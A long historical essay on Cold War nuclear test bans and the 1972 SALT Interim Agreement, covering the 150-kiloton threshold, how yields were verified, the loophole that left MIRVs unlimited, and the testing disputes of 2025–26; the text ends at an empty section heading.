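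The safeguard on underground testing lasted longer and became an argument against a broader ban. In 1977, while the Carter administration was reviewing its policy on a comprehensive treaty, the Joint Chiefs repeated that an aggressive underground testing program was essential. According to a Department of Defense history, they justified the program as "in keeping with the safeguards" of the 1963 treaty, even though that treaty was meant to lead to the end of testing.

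### Fallout, costs and public pressure

The treaty's greatest success was in public health. The world's nuclear powers set off 117 explosions in the open in 1962, and the only one in 1964 was China's first bomb. Burr and Montford cite a tentative 2001 government study that found fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Some underground explosions still vented radioactive gas. But according to the Department of Energy, monitors detected radioactivity off the site from every Nevada test before September 1961 and from no later test, except where the department's list notes otherwise.

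France and China refused to sign the treaty, which they saw as superpower hypocrisy. Fedchenko counts 46 French atmospheric tests from 1966 to 1974 and 23 Chinese ones from 1964 to 1980. Burr and Montford give 50 French tests in the Pacific, but that figure matches France's atmospheric total for all years, including four tests in 1960 and 1961. Those 69 French and Chinese tests were still far fewer than the superpowers had carried out in the atmosphere in 1962 alone.

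Kennedy also wanted the ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Underground tests cost more than tests in the atmosphere. American officials had known this since at least 1958, when a general told the Atomic Energy Commission that explosions suspended from balloons were cheaper, according to minutes published by ICAAD. The treaty therefore made a first test more expensive for countries that signed, but not illegal. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognized this and thought the ban was "worth a try" anyway. India signed the treaty and in 1974 carried out its first nuclear explosion underground. China, the country that worried Kennedy most, did not join and tested in the atmosphere fourteen months after the signing.

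The effect on public opposition is harder to measure. Fear of fallout had made testing a mass political issue, especially after an American explosion in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Kennedy appealed to the same fear in *The President's News Conference* on 12 September 1963, where he said the treaty would benefit everyone's children and grandchildren. Explosions deep under the Nevada desert did not threaten milk or children in the same way. Burr and Montford write that the treaty eased anxiety about fallout and made underground tests "a routine event", which in their view helped the superpowers develop new weapons. They also say that the movement for a test ban revived as the Cold War ended, which implies a long lull. This fits the argument that the treaty made testing politically sustainable, though other causes may have contributed to the lull, and nobody can know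 how long voters would have tolerated continued fallout.

Defenders of the treaty compare it with unlimited testing. Kennedy argued in a television address on 26 July that a limited ban was "safer by far" than an unlimited arms race, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had judged the country safer with a test ban than without one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, credits the treaty with limiting fallout and laying the groundwork for the comprehensive ban of 1996. The defenders are clearly right about fallout. Without the treaty, the superpowers would probably have kept testing in the atmosphere, where they could develop new warheads without an underground exemption.

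The 1963 treaty may not have been the best ban available. In the spring of 1960, American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a temporary moratorium on those. They hoped to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement there disappeared.

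## The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests

The treaty of 1963 moved testing underground, and in 1974 the superpowers first limited the size of underground explosions. The Soviet Union was pressing for a complete ban, but the United States resisted because it doubted that it could verify one or keep its weapons reliable without tests. In March Kissinger, by then secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed to ban explosions above some yield still to be chosen. India's first nuclear explosion, in May, made the matter more urgent. After five weeks of talks in Moscow, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July. It prohibits underground weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

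### Settling on 150

Accounts differ on how the two sides arrived at 150 kilotons. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, recalled in 1984 that the American military had wanted 600. Kissinger thought this far too high and agreed on 200 with Gromyko, but then decided that was also too high, so Nixon proposed 150 at the summit. According to Hyland, Gromyko kept arguing for 200 after Brezhnev had accepted 150. Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the United States was clearly going to choose a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, though some delegates wanted a higher one, and that the delegation left the choice to the summit.

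The 1974 papers fit Ifft's account better. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) told the departments in June that the threshold had to be at least 100 kilotons. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), from the same month, asked for a limit at seismic magnitude 5.8, a measure of the tremor rather than the explosion itself. Kissinger's aides had equated a magnitude of 5.75 with about 140 kilotons in hard rock. But the two agencies also wanted five larger tests a year for a limited period, which may explain the memory of 600.

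The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit records Kissinger's report that the Americans had offered 150 kilotons that morning. Brezhnev accepted the figure as "a big concession on our part", which suggests that his side had wanted a higher limit. Gromyko's only recorded contribution on the number is to supply the word "kilotons", and the memorandum does not mention the quarrel over 200.

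In March, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had warned Kissinger in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* that a threshold of about 140 kilotons would be "an international laughing matter" without a firm commitment to lower it over time. They called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement", but still thought it the safest course if he needed to offer something on testing, because it was easier to verify than a full ban and would meet less opposition at home.

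The two sides never committed to lowering the limit. Brezhnev asked for a target date for a full ban, and the Americans refused. At a later meeting, Kissinger and Gromyko dropped the words "including consideration of reducing the levels" from the article on future talks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. That left both sides with a duty to keep tests to a minimum and continue negotiating, but no number or date.

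### Tests before and after the deadline

Both countries had been testing well above the limit. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons in 1972–76, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons, and at least 13 American ones. The American figure includes Cannikin, a test of a missile-defense warhead in the Aleutian Islands with a yield of just under five megatons. But Ifft dates Cannikin to 1971, and the Department of Energy's official list gives 6 November 1971, so his American count should be at least 12. The list isn't precise enough to confirm those 12, because it gives many yields only as ranges, such as 20 to 200 kilotons.

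Even so, the two sides probably gave up less under the treaty than these counts suggest. Large explosions in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas, and Cannikin had caused a public uproar. Ifft recalls that multimegaton tests no longer seemed necessary. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt judged that the Soviet Union had probably already tested the warheads for its new MIRVed missiles.

Both sides also had 21 months to finish their larger tests before the limit took effect. Nixon had ordered that all essential tests above 100 kilotons be completed by 1 January 1976. At the summit, Gromyko proposed starting the limit on that date, but Kissinger called it impossible. Kissinger suggested 27 May and then 15 April, and they agreed on 31 March after Gromyko offered it. According to the official list, the United States conducted several large tests in the last weeks before the deadline, including two on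 17 March. As in 1962, the coming limit seems to have moved tests earlier, so the treaty may have caused some of the testing in Ifft's count.

The treaty's promise to keep tests to a minimum had no visible effect on their number. By Fedchenko's annual counts, American tests fell from an average of 26 a year in 1970–75 to 18 in 1976–84, but this continued a decline that began before the treaty. Soviet tests, including civilian explosions, rose from 20 a year to 25 over the same periods.

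The limit had a clearer effect on the size of American tests. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) reproduce the distribution of yields for 1980–84, which has one peak at 5 to 15 kilotons and another just under 150. They attribute the second peak to the treaty. In 1974 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected the Soviets to test right up to the threshold and the United States to stay cautiously below it, but the American laboratories designed to the limit too.

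### Large warheads from smaller tests

The limit applied only to tests, so it did not prevent the deployment of larger weapons. The W88, the larger warhead of the American Trident II submarine missile, entered service around 1990 with an estimated yield of about 475 kilotons, three times the limit. The explanation lies in what designers can learn from tests of different sizes.

A modern strategic warhead works in two stages. In the first stage, called the primary, chemical explosives compress a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts. A little deuterium and tritium gas in the core then fuses and releases neutrons that boost the reaction. X-rays from the primary compress and ignite the second stage, called the secondary, which supplies most of the yield. Von Hippel and his co-authors used public information to estimate how large an explosion each step needs.

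| Yield of the test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 kilogram of TNT | Whether the core compresses properly, which matters for safety |
| About 0.4 to 1 kiloton | Whether boosting begins |
| About 5 to 15 kilotons | Whether the primary is hot enough to ignite a secondary |

Under the 150-kiloton limit, a laboratory could test any primary in full and a secondary at reduced yield. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted in 1974 that a threshold would inhibit improvements in larger weapons but not prevent them.

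*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, described another route to large warheads under the limit. It complained that the United States had to use older designs for the MX and Trident II warheads because those were the only ones it had been able to test at full yield before the treaty. Even slight later changes could affect performance, it added, and nobody could now test the final versions at full yield. The W88 may owe something to both routes, but the public record does not settle how much. The ceiling made large warheads harder to perfect but did not keep them out of the arsenal.

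### Measuring Soviet tests

American seismologists had to estimate Soviet yields from tremors recorded thousands of kilometers away. The strength of the tremor from a given explosion depends on the rock, the water in it and the path the waves take. The hard rock of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted more of the blast's energy than the softer rock of Nevada, so analysts who relied on Nevada experience overestimated Soviet yields. The uncertainty was about a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could look as large as 300 kilotons or as small as 75.

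Even the people who built the devices could not predict yields precisely. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have narrowed the uncertainty, but only once they had ratified the treaty.

Ratification had to wait for a second treaty, because Kissinger told Gromyko that the United States would not complete it until they had dealt with peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union wanted to use these for projects such as digging a canal to turn northern rivers south, but no one can tell a device for moving earth from a weapon. The companion treaty of 28 May 1976 applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion but allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons, with observers on site. It classified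 explosions by location instead of intent, counting any at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any elsewhere as peaceful. By then both countries had lost interest in large civilian explosions, and they never really used the treaty.

The Senate held hearings on both treaties in 1977 but did not consent to ratification. Each government had promised in 1976 to observe the limit in the meantime, and by their own account both did so until 1990, without the data exchange that the negotiators had thought essential for verifying compliance.

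Accusations of Soviet cheating soon appeared in American newspapers. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), Under Secretary of State Philip Habib testified that most of the evidence so far suggested Soviet compliance, though nobody could be certain about tests near the limit. The same year, the Carter administration adopted a new method for estimating the yields of Soviet tests, which according to the Heritage Foundation roughly halved the estimates.

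Heritage regarded the new method as an excuse and argued from relative yields instead. Tests at the same site share the same distortion, so analysts can compare them. Those after 1978 looked about twice as powerful as those of 1976–78. If the earlier tests had been at 150 kilotons, the later ones were at about 300. If the later ones were legal, the Soviet Union had spent nearly three years testing at half the permitted yield, which Heritage did not believe.

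That second possibility is less strange than Heritage made it sound, since Kissinger's aides had expected their own side to stay well under the threshold for fear of breaching it. British seismologists, who corrected better for the difference in rock, also estimated lower Soviet yields, and after years of argument the Americans accepted that their estimates were more accurate. Ifft knows of no conclusive evidence on whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, and says it is unclear how often the United States did so by accident.

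A direct measurement of yield ended the dispute. In 1986 President Reagan, under pressure from the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to accept a full ban, offered to negotiate further limits once the two countries had solved the verification problem in the existing treaties. American scientists proposed lowering a cable into a hole beside the device and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it. That rate gives the speed of the wave, which depends on the yield when measured close to the explosion.

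A Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The experiment was meant to help enforce the 150-kiloton limit, but Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side, said in 2005 that the Nevada explosion had measured 180 kilotons. Both governments were satisfied nonetheless. New protocols gave each side the right to use the cable method on tests above 50 kilotons and to inspect the sites of tests above 35 kilotons. The two treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990.

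### The case for one kiloton

The treaty had few supporters in Washington. Many arms control advocates thought 150 kilotons was far too high and feared that the treaty would delay a full test ban, while advocates of testing feared that it would lead to one. The Heritage Foundation wanted to test above the limit because it believed that only warheads in the megaton range could destroy the most heavily hardened Soviet targets, and that better accuracy could not always make up for a smaller explosion.

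These criticisms can't both be wholly right. The cluster of American tests just under 150 kilotons shows that the limit mattered to weapon designers, who would presumably have tested at higher yields without it. But it still left them free to develop most of what they wanted.

Von Hippel and his co-authors proposed a one-kiloton limit, with a quota of about one test a year at 5 to 15 kilotons, that would stop most new designs. They chose one kiloton because a strict limit at that yield would keep designers from properly testing a boosted primary, and so prevent new types of weapon above a few kilotons.

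The quota was a response to the weapons laboratories' argument that old warheads might become unreliable without testing. Between 1970 and 1985, only eight American tests were justified by the need to correct defects in stockpiled weapons, and a similar number probably investigated how serious a defect was. Reliability therefore accounted for about one test a year out of roughly 20. Nearly all the problems were in primaries. Certifying even a modestly improved warhead took about ten tests, so a laboratory that used the whole quota on one new design would have needed a decade.

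The military also used nuclear explosions to find out whether its equipment would survive them. The three authors replied that equipment 40 meters from a one-kiloton explosion receives about the same radiation as equipment 500 meters from a 150-kiloton one. Most tests of this kind were already small.

The proposal had some political support. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring stations on its territory. Negotiators from the two chambers later dropped the measure, and the House passed it again in May 1987. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, said he could support a few tests a year at 10 to 15 kilotons and the rest at one or two.

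The weak point of a one-kiloton limit was verification. Experts believed that 25 to 30 seismic stations inside each country could detect explosions of a few kilotons, and perhaps smaller ones, even if the tester muffled them in a large cavern. But enforcing the limit would have required accurate measurement of very small yields, and the two sides had been unable to agree on large ones for a decade. Proponents also conceded that the limit would leave room for exotic weapons of less than a kiloton, so it would have reduced permitted testing without ending it.

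### A stand-in for the full ban

The treaty did become an argument against further limits on testing. A Reagan administration spokesman, quoted by von Hippel and his co-authors, said in 1987 that security demanded some testing "as permitted by existing treaties". He was using the treaties to legitimize testing, though the administration would have had other arguments for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had used the treaty in a similar way a decade earlier. Their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that in March 1977 they opposed a comprehensive ban and, if negotiations went ahead anyway, wanted the two threshold treaties ratified as soon as possible. In 1978 they argued that a ban permitting tests up to the level at which verification was adequate would serve the country best.

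Reagan's 1986 offer had the same effect, whatever its purpose. He had already canceled the negotiations on a comprehensive test ban that Carter had begun with Britain and the Soviet Union. He now put repairing a twelve-year-old treaty ahead of any new limit, and the repair took four years.

The treaty is much less likely to have displaced a full ban in 1974. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission disliked even a threshold, partly because they saw it as a slippery slope, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reported that both opposed a complete ban far more strongly. Without the treaty, there would probably have been no new limit that summer.

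The same two advisers also saw a risk that India and Israel, which had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, might sign a treaty with a high threshold, which would "lend them respectability and protect their nuclear options". Gromyko wanted to open the treaty to other countries, but Kissinger refused, saying that he did not suppose the Soviets wanted to share geological data with China. So the limit never gave a third country formal permission to test up to 150 kilotons.

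The treaty helped prepare for a full ban mainly by giving both sides practical experience. American and Soviet testers visited each other's sites, measured each other's explosions and got used to inspections that Khrushchev had once treated as espionage. This made later negotiations easier, but it did not stop the testing. Gorbachev declared a moratorium in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and the US Congress imposed one in 1992. President Clinton extended the American moratorium and agreed to negotiate a comprehensive treaty. By the time both countries stopped testing, Soviet teams had monitored only two American tests under the new rules, and American teams never monitored a Soviet one.

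### The comprehensive ban and the disputes of 2025–26

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its yield or purpose, but it takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2026, on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that a 179th country had recently ratified it but that it was still not in force (*Договор, не испытанный временем*). Since the 1990s, the largest nuclear powers have relied on voluntary moratoria on testing.

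Those moratoria came into doubt in the autumn of 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that testing warheads is the Department of Energy's job. Some people took the order to mean explosions and others to mean missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up. Specialists interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, warned that full American tests would lead other countries to test as well and give them a chance to catch up. The Joint Chiefs of the 1960s had seen testing as the way to keep an American lead, but now that the United States has carried out more than a thousand tests, a universal stop may protect that lead better.

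Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both deny it, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The charge against China involves a technique that had worried Kissinger's advisers in 1974, in which a nuclear device is set off in a cavity that weakens its tremor. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect small nuclear explosions muffled this way. The argument under the 150-kiloton limit was over a factor of two near the top of the permitted range, while under a complete ban it concerns explosions so small that a country might hide them altogether.

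In November 2026, Robert Floyd, head of the organization preparing to run the comprehensive test ban treaty, warned that a return to testing could set off a "domino effect", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织* (2026). If Russia and the United States resumed underground tests, the 1974 limit would apply to them again. Ifft noted that both threshold treaties remained in force after the comprehensive ban, but doubted that either country had the equipment and trained inspectors to enforce them at short notice.

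## The 1972 SALT agreement and the growth in warheads

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreement limiting the missiles that deliver nuclear weapons in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with a treaty restricting missile defenses. The Interim Agreement, as it was called, was to last five years while negotiators worked on a more complete one. It limited launchers but not warheads, and over the following years both countries put many more warheads on roughly the same number of missiles.

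### What the agreement limited

The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces the agreement with its protocol and the delegations' statements. Neither side could start building more fixed launchers for land-based ICBMs after 1 July 1972, though each could finish silos already under construction. Neither could convert silos for light missiles, or for types deployed before 1964, into silos for modern heavy missiles. The protocol allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Above a set starting level, each new submarine launcher had to replace an old launcher.

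The rule on heavy missiles reflected American worry about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. According to *SALT II*, a study by the US defense secretary's historical office, the SS-9 was the only Soviet missile in 1972 that could threaten American Minuteman silos.

Within these limits, both sides could modernize and replace their missiles. Gerard Smith and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, agreed that modernization could enlarge a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but they could not agree on what counted as a heavy missile. On the day of the signing, the American delegation declared that it would treat any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light one then in service as heavy, but this did not bind the Soviet Union. By 1974 the Pentagon was alarmed by two new Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, which combined large payloads with MIRVs and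 better accuracy.

The agreement did not limit warheads, accuracy, or bombers. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) explains that the Soviet Union wanted to count American aircraft based in Europe but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The United States had about 450 B-52 bombers and the Soviet Union about 190 heavy bombers, so leaving bombers out suited the Americans.

The agreement also did not limit mobile land-based missiles. The Americans wanted to ban them because they are hard to count, while the Soviet delegation argued that a freeze should not apply to weapons neither side had. Six days before the signing, the Americans withdrew their proposal and said they would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The omission seems to have made little difference to long-range missiles. In a declaration of June 1979, reproduced by the Federation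 of American Scientists (1979), the Soviet Union listed 1,398 ICBM launchers, all fixed.

### Which limits left room to grow

The missile limits in the 1972 agreement don't fit well with critics' frequent claim that the SALT limits were higher than existing forces. The OSD Historical Office makes this claim about both SALT agreements, writing that their limits were ceilings and therefore let each side increase its missiles and bombers.

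| | US forces, May 1972 | US limit | Soviet forces, May 1972 | Soviet limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed land-based launchers | 1,054 | No new starts | 1,618 (estimate) | No new starts |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 710, with trade-ins | 740 | 950, with trade-ins |
| Heavy bombers | About 450 | None | About 190 | None |
| Missile warheads | Not counted | None | Not counted | None |

The Soviet missile figures include launchers under construction. The agreement gives no number for land-based missiles because it only forbids new construction. The figure of 1,618 is an American estimate from the official narrative in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021). Kieninger gives 1,607. He also treats 740 and 656 as the submarine ceilings, although these were the levels above which new launchers had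 to replace older ones. The Pentagon history gives the United States 744 submarine launchers, but the protocol sets the limit at 710.

The agreement left no room for growth in land-based missiles if silos under construction count as existing forces. The Soviet Union could still increase the number of missiles ready to fire by finishing the silos it had started, but the limit already included those silos.

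The agreement let the United States add 54 launchers at sea and the Soviet Union 210, but each country had to give up an equal number of older launchers. If both gave up only old land-based launchers, the United States would end with 1,000 launchers on land and 710 at sea, and the Soviet Union with 1,408 and 950. Each side could thus replace old missiles with modern ones at sea while its total stayed the same, at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

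The starting level of 740 may have been higher than the Soviet Union's actual total. The briefing notes say that the Soviet Union had "about the same number" of modern submarines and missiles as the United States, counting those under construction, and the United States had 656 missiles. If that wording is accurate, the Soviet Union could have added some launchers before it had to retire any.

The Soviet Union was better able than the United States to use its allowance. Existing American submarines carried 16 missiles each, so three more would have added 48. But the next American submarine could not be ready before 1978, after the agreement was due to expire. The Soviet Union was already building eight or nine submarines a year. By June 1979 it had 950 submarine launchers, its full allowance, and 220 fewer land-based launchers than the 1972 estimate, so it had retired old missiles as the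 agreement required.

### How MIRVs stayed outside the agreement

The agreement's most important gap was that it set no limit on warheads, and the decisions that led to this gap began well before SALT. President Johnson authorized the American MIRV program in January 1965, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses and partly because extra warheads were cheaper than extra missiles. The State Department and McNamara, still defense secretary, came to oppose the program because they expected the Soviet Union to follow. In January 1967, State Department experts proposed a general ban on testing new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs.

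The first test flight took place on 16 August 1968. Johnson's instructions for the planned talks neither proposed a MIRV ban nor ruled one out, and the delegation was to refer any Soviet proposal for a ban to Washington. Kieninger cites Raymond Garthoff, a SALT official, who believed Johnson would have been ready to propose one. But Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia four days after the test, and the talks did not begin.

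When Nixon took office, there was still time to stop the MIRV program at the testing stage. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of MIRVed ICBMs and planned 21 more over the next year. Satellites and radar could observe test flights, which made a ban on testing easier to verify than a ban on deployment. The House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings that July and August, when 113 members of Congress were backing resolutions for a moratorium on MIRV development.

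Smith's "Stop Where We Are" freeze would also have banned testing of new missiles and warheads. His agency's analysis, discussed in the State Department's minutes of the 19 June meeting, projected that under the freeze 79 percent of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978, compared with 44 percent without any agreement. It also warned that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman force. On these figures, MIRVs threatened the United States at least as much as they helped it.

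Nixon and his military advisers disagreed. The Joint Chiefs argued that a test ban would limit technology, and they considered such limits neither desirable nor feasible. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* added that a ban could prevent the United States from developing hedges against cheating. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban would leave fewer warheads for retaliation after a Soviet attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. That objection made sense if the Soviet Union was going to build large missile defenses, but it was much weaker if an agreement also limited those defenses, as the final one did.

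The position of Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, was harder to determine. Kieninger reads a June 1969 memorandum as Laird's admission that a MIRV ban was in the American interest. Laird is more guarded in the closing paragraphs of his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President's Assistant*, where he asks only whether the United States could "under some circumstances, eventually accept" a ban. Kieninger adds that by the autumn Laird opposed a ban because he doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile defenses.

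Nixon forbade Smith to propose the freeze to the Soviet delegation. When exploratory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the Americans had no authority to explore Soviet views on MIRVs, and the Soviet delegation did not raise the subject either. Smith had told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests was the only thing the Soviets might consider a fair exchange for stopping their missile construction.

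### Two offers that could not meet

In the spring of 1970, officials prepared four negotiating options, three of which permitted MIRVs. Nixon grew bored with the discussion and let Kissinger choose. Congress wanted a MIRV ban, and the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. Kissinger therefore included a ban in the American proposal, but on terms he expected Moscow to refuse.

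| | American offer, April 1970 | Soviet reply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspections on site | Required | None |

The American terms would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing MIRVs just as the United States was finishing its own tests. American factories could still have produced working warheads to deploy if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet terms would have halted the American program just before deployment while letting Soviet engineers catch up through testing. They also included a ban on production, which was the part satellites were least able to check.

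Each offer was therefore almost certain to fail, but the evidence of intent is much stronger for the American side. Kieninger reconstructs Kissinger's purpose from White House papers. He gives only the terms of the Soviet reply, which could have been an honest attempt to protect a country that was behind.

In the 1972 briefing notes, American officials blamed Moscow, writing that the Soviet Union had in effect rejected American efforts to limit MIRVs. They also described testing and deployment as the most verifiable activities. This was reasonable for testing, but the claim about deployment contradicted what the CIA's representative had said about verification in July 1969.

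John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, wrote to Nixon in June 1970 that the proposal exposed the government to the charge of being unreasonable and "almost insures a new round of arms competition". His committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers believed that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. McCloy also doubted that anyone could negotiate a ban later if the talks dropped it.

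The United States finished its MIRV tests that summer. A test ban after that would have preserved an American monopoly. In May 1971 McCloy warned again that simple numerical limits on missiles would leave the two sides free to compete in MIRVs. Later that month Nixon announced a tentative deal on the form of the talks, and the final agreement left MIRVs out.

In June 1972 Kissinger presented the omission to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as an advantage. He said the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States was ahead. Smith had warned about such permitted competition, but Kissinger was confident that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

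In March 1973, less than a year after the agreement, Kissinger warned the new head of the American delegation that without limits on Soviet MIRVs "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he asked Brezhnev not to test land-based MIRVs while the United States kept the ones it had deployed, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger admitted in a private call in August that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet Union had begun testing MIRVs that summer, and it started deploying them in 1974.

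### Counting the warheads

Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, compared the American and Soviet arsenals in a letter of 7 June 1972 to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. He gave totals of about 5,900 warheads for the American missiles permitted under SALT and about 3,700 for the Soviet ones. The table lists these figures with the other evidence for the decade.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union | What the figure covers |
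|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–80 | Doubled | Tripled | Deployed warheads (Miller) |
| June 1972 | About 5,900 | About 3,700 | Warheads on permitted missiles (Haig) |
| From 1974 | – | About 500 more a year | Warheads on land-based missiles (Kieninger) |
| June 1979 | – | 752 MIRVed launchers out of 2,348 | Missiles on land and at sea (Federation of American Scientists) |

Haig's figures are hard to treat as a count of weapons in service, because they refer to the missiles that SALT permitted and the American MIRV program was unfinished. His Soviet total averages about 1.6 warheads for each of 2,358 launchers, two years before the first Soviet MIRVs. It may include clusters of warheads that fall around a single target, which the Soviet Union was developing, or assume that warheads would be added later. Multiplying his totals by Miller's growth rates would therefore give false precision.

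In 1979 the Soviet Union declared 608 MIRVed launchers on land and 144 at sea, up from none at the start of 1974. With one warhead per missile, its 2,348 launchers would have carried 2,348 warheads. If the 752 MIRVed missiles carried an average of five each, an illustrative figure, the total would have been 5,356. Almost all of that growth would have come from replacing single-warhead missiles with MIRVed ones.

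The US arsenal could grow in the same way. The briefing notes describe how the United States could go beyond its planned doubling of Minuteman warheads if the Soviet Union deployed many MIRVs. Fitting MIRVs to the rest of the Minuteman force would add nearly 1,000 warheads, and loading more warheads onto submarine missiles, which would reduce their range somewhat, would add 1,500 to 2,000. Together, these steps could have added up to 3,000 warheads without any new launchers.

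These figures leave out bombers, which were also becoming more capable. About 280 B-52s were to carry a new short-range missile, each with room for up to 20. Fully loaded, the bombers would have carried 5,600 missiles, nearly as many weapons as Haig counted across the whole American missile force.

The highest forecasts of Soviet warhead growth depended on deployment speeding up a great deal. Kieninger reports that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. At the rate he gives of 500 a year, a decade of deployment would have added only 5,000, though that was still a large increase.

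### New weapons as the price of the freeze

The administration had trouble explaining why it had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. Marshall Wright, a deputy assistant secretary who handled relations with Congress, warned the day before the signing that it would not help to say that the Soviet Union had an active building program and the United States did not. He predicted that most Americans would answer, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

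Part of the answer was to promise new weapons. The May 1972 *Special SALT Briefing Notes* call for Congress to approve the agreements early and to strongly support the B-1 bomber, a missile defense site at Washington and the Undersea Long-Range Missile System, which the navy later renamed Trident. The online transcription attributes the notes to the office of "Secretary of State Kissinger", but he did not hold that post until 1973, so the heading must have been added later.

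ULMS was to have a missile with a range of 4,000 nautical miles. On both existing and new submarines, it would have expanded the area they could fire from, from about 4 million square miles of ocean to 35 million. The agreement allowed this because each side could modernize its missiles. The notes present this freedom as an achievement. Officials were to say that the deal interrupts Soviet momentum and "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV) or can do (ULMS)".

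According to the notes, the programs would also give the Soviet Union a reason to bargain in the next round of talks, because ULMS and the B-1 would be nearing readiness when the Interim Agreement expired. Depending on the outcome, the Americans could then use the new submarines to replace old ones or add them to the fleet. In the spring of 1974 Kissinger considered giving up either the B-1 or Trident in return for Soviet concessions, but Kieninger describes this as an idea Kissinger toyed with in private.

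According to the OSD Historical Office, the Joint Chiefs supported SALT on the condition that research and development of new strategic weapons continue, much as they had supported the 1963 test ban on the condition that underground testing continue. Nixon was sympathetic, and told Laird and the Chiefs at a meeting in August 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

The briefing notes are good evidence of legitimation because they contain instructions for officials to use an arms control agreement as a reason to fund arms. They are weaker evidence that SALT caused the programs, since the navy already planned to launch ULMS submarines in the 1980s and B-1 development was under way. Kieninger goes further and writes that the agreement forced the administration to spend more on strategic weapons. The agreement may well have sped up Trident or protected it from cuts, but the notes record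 only a plan for persuading Congress, not its effect on any vote.

### What the freeze may have stopped

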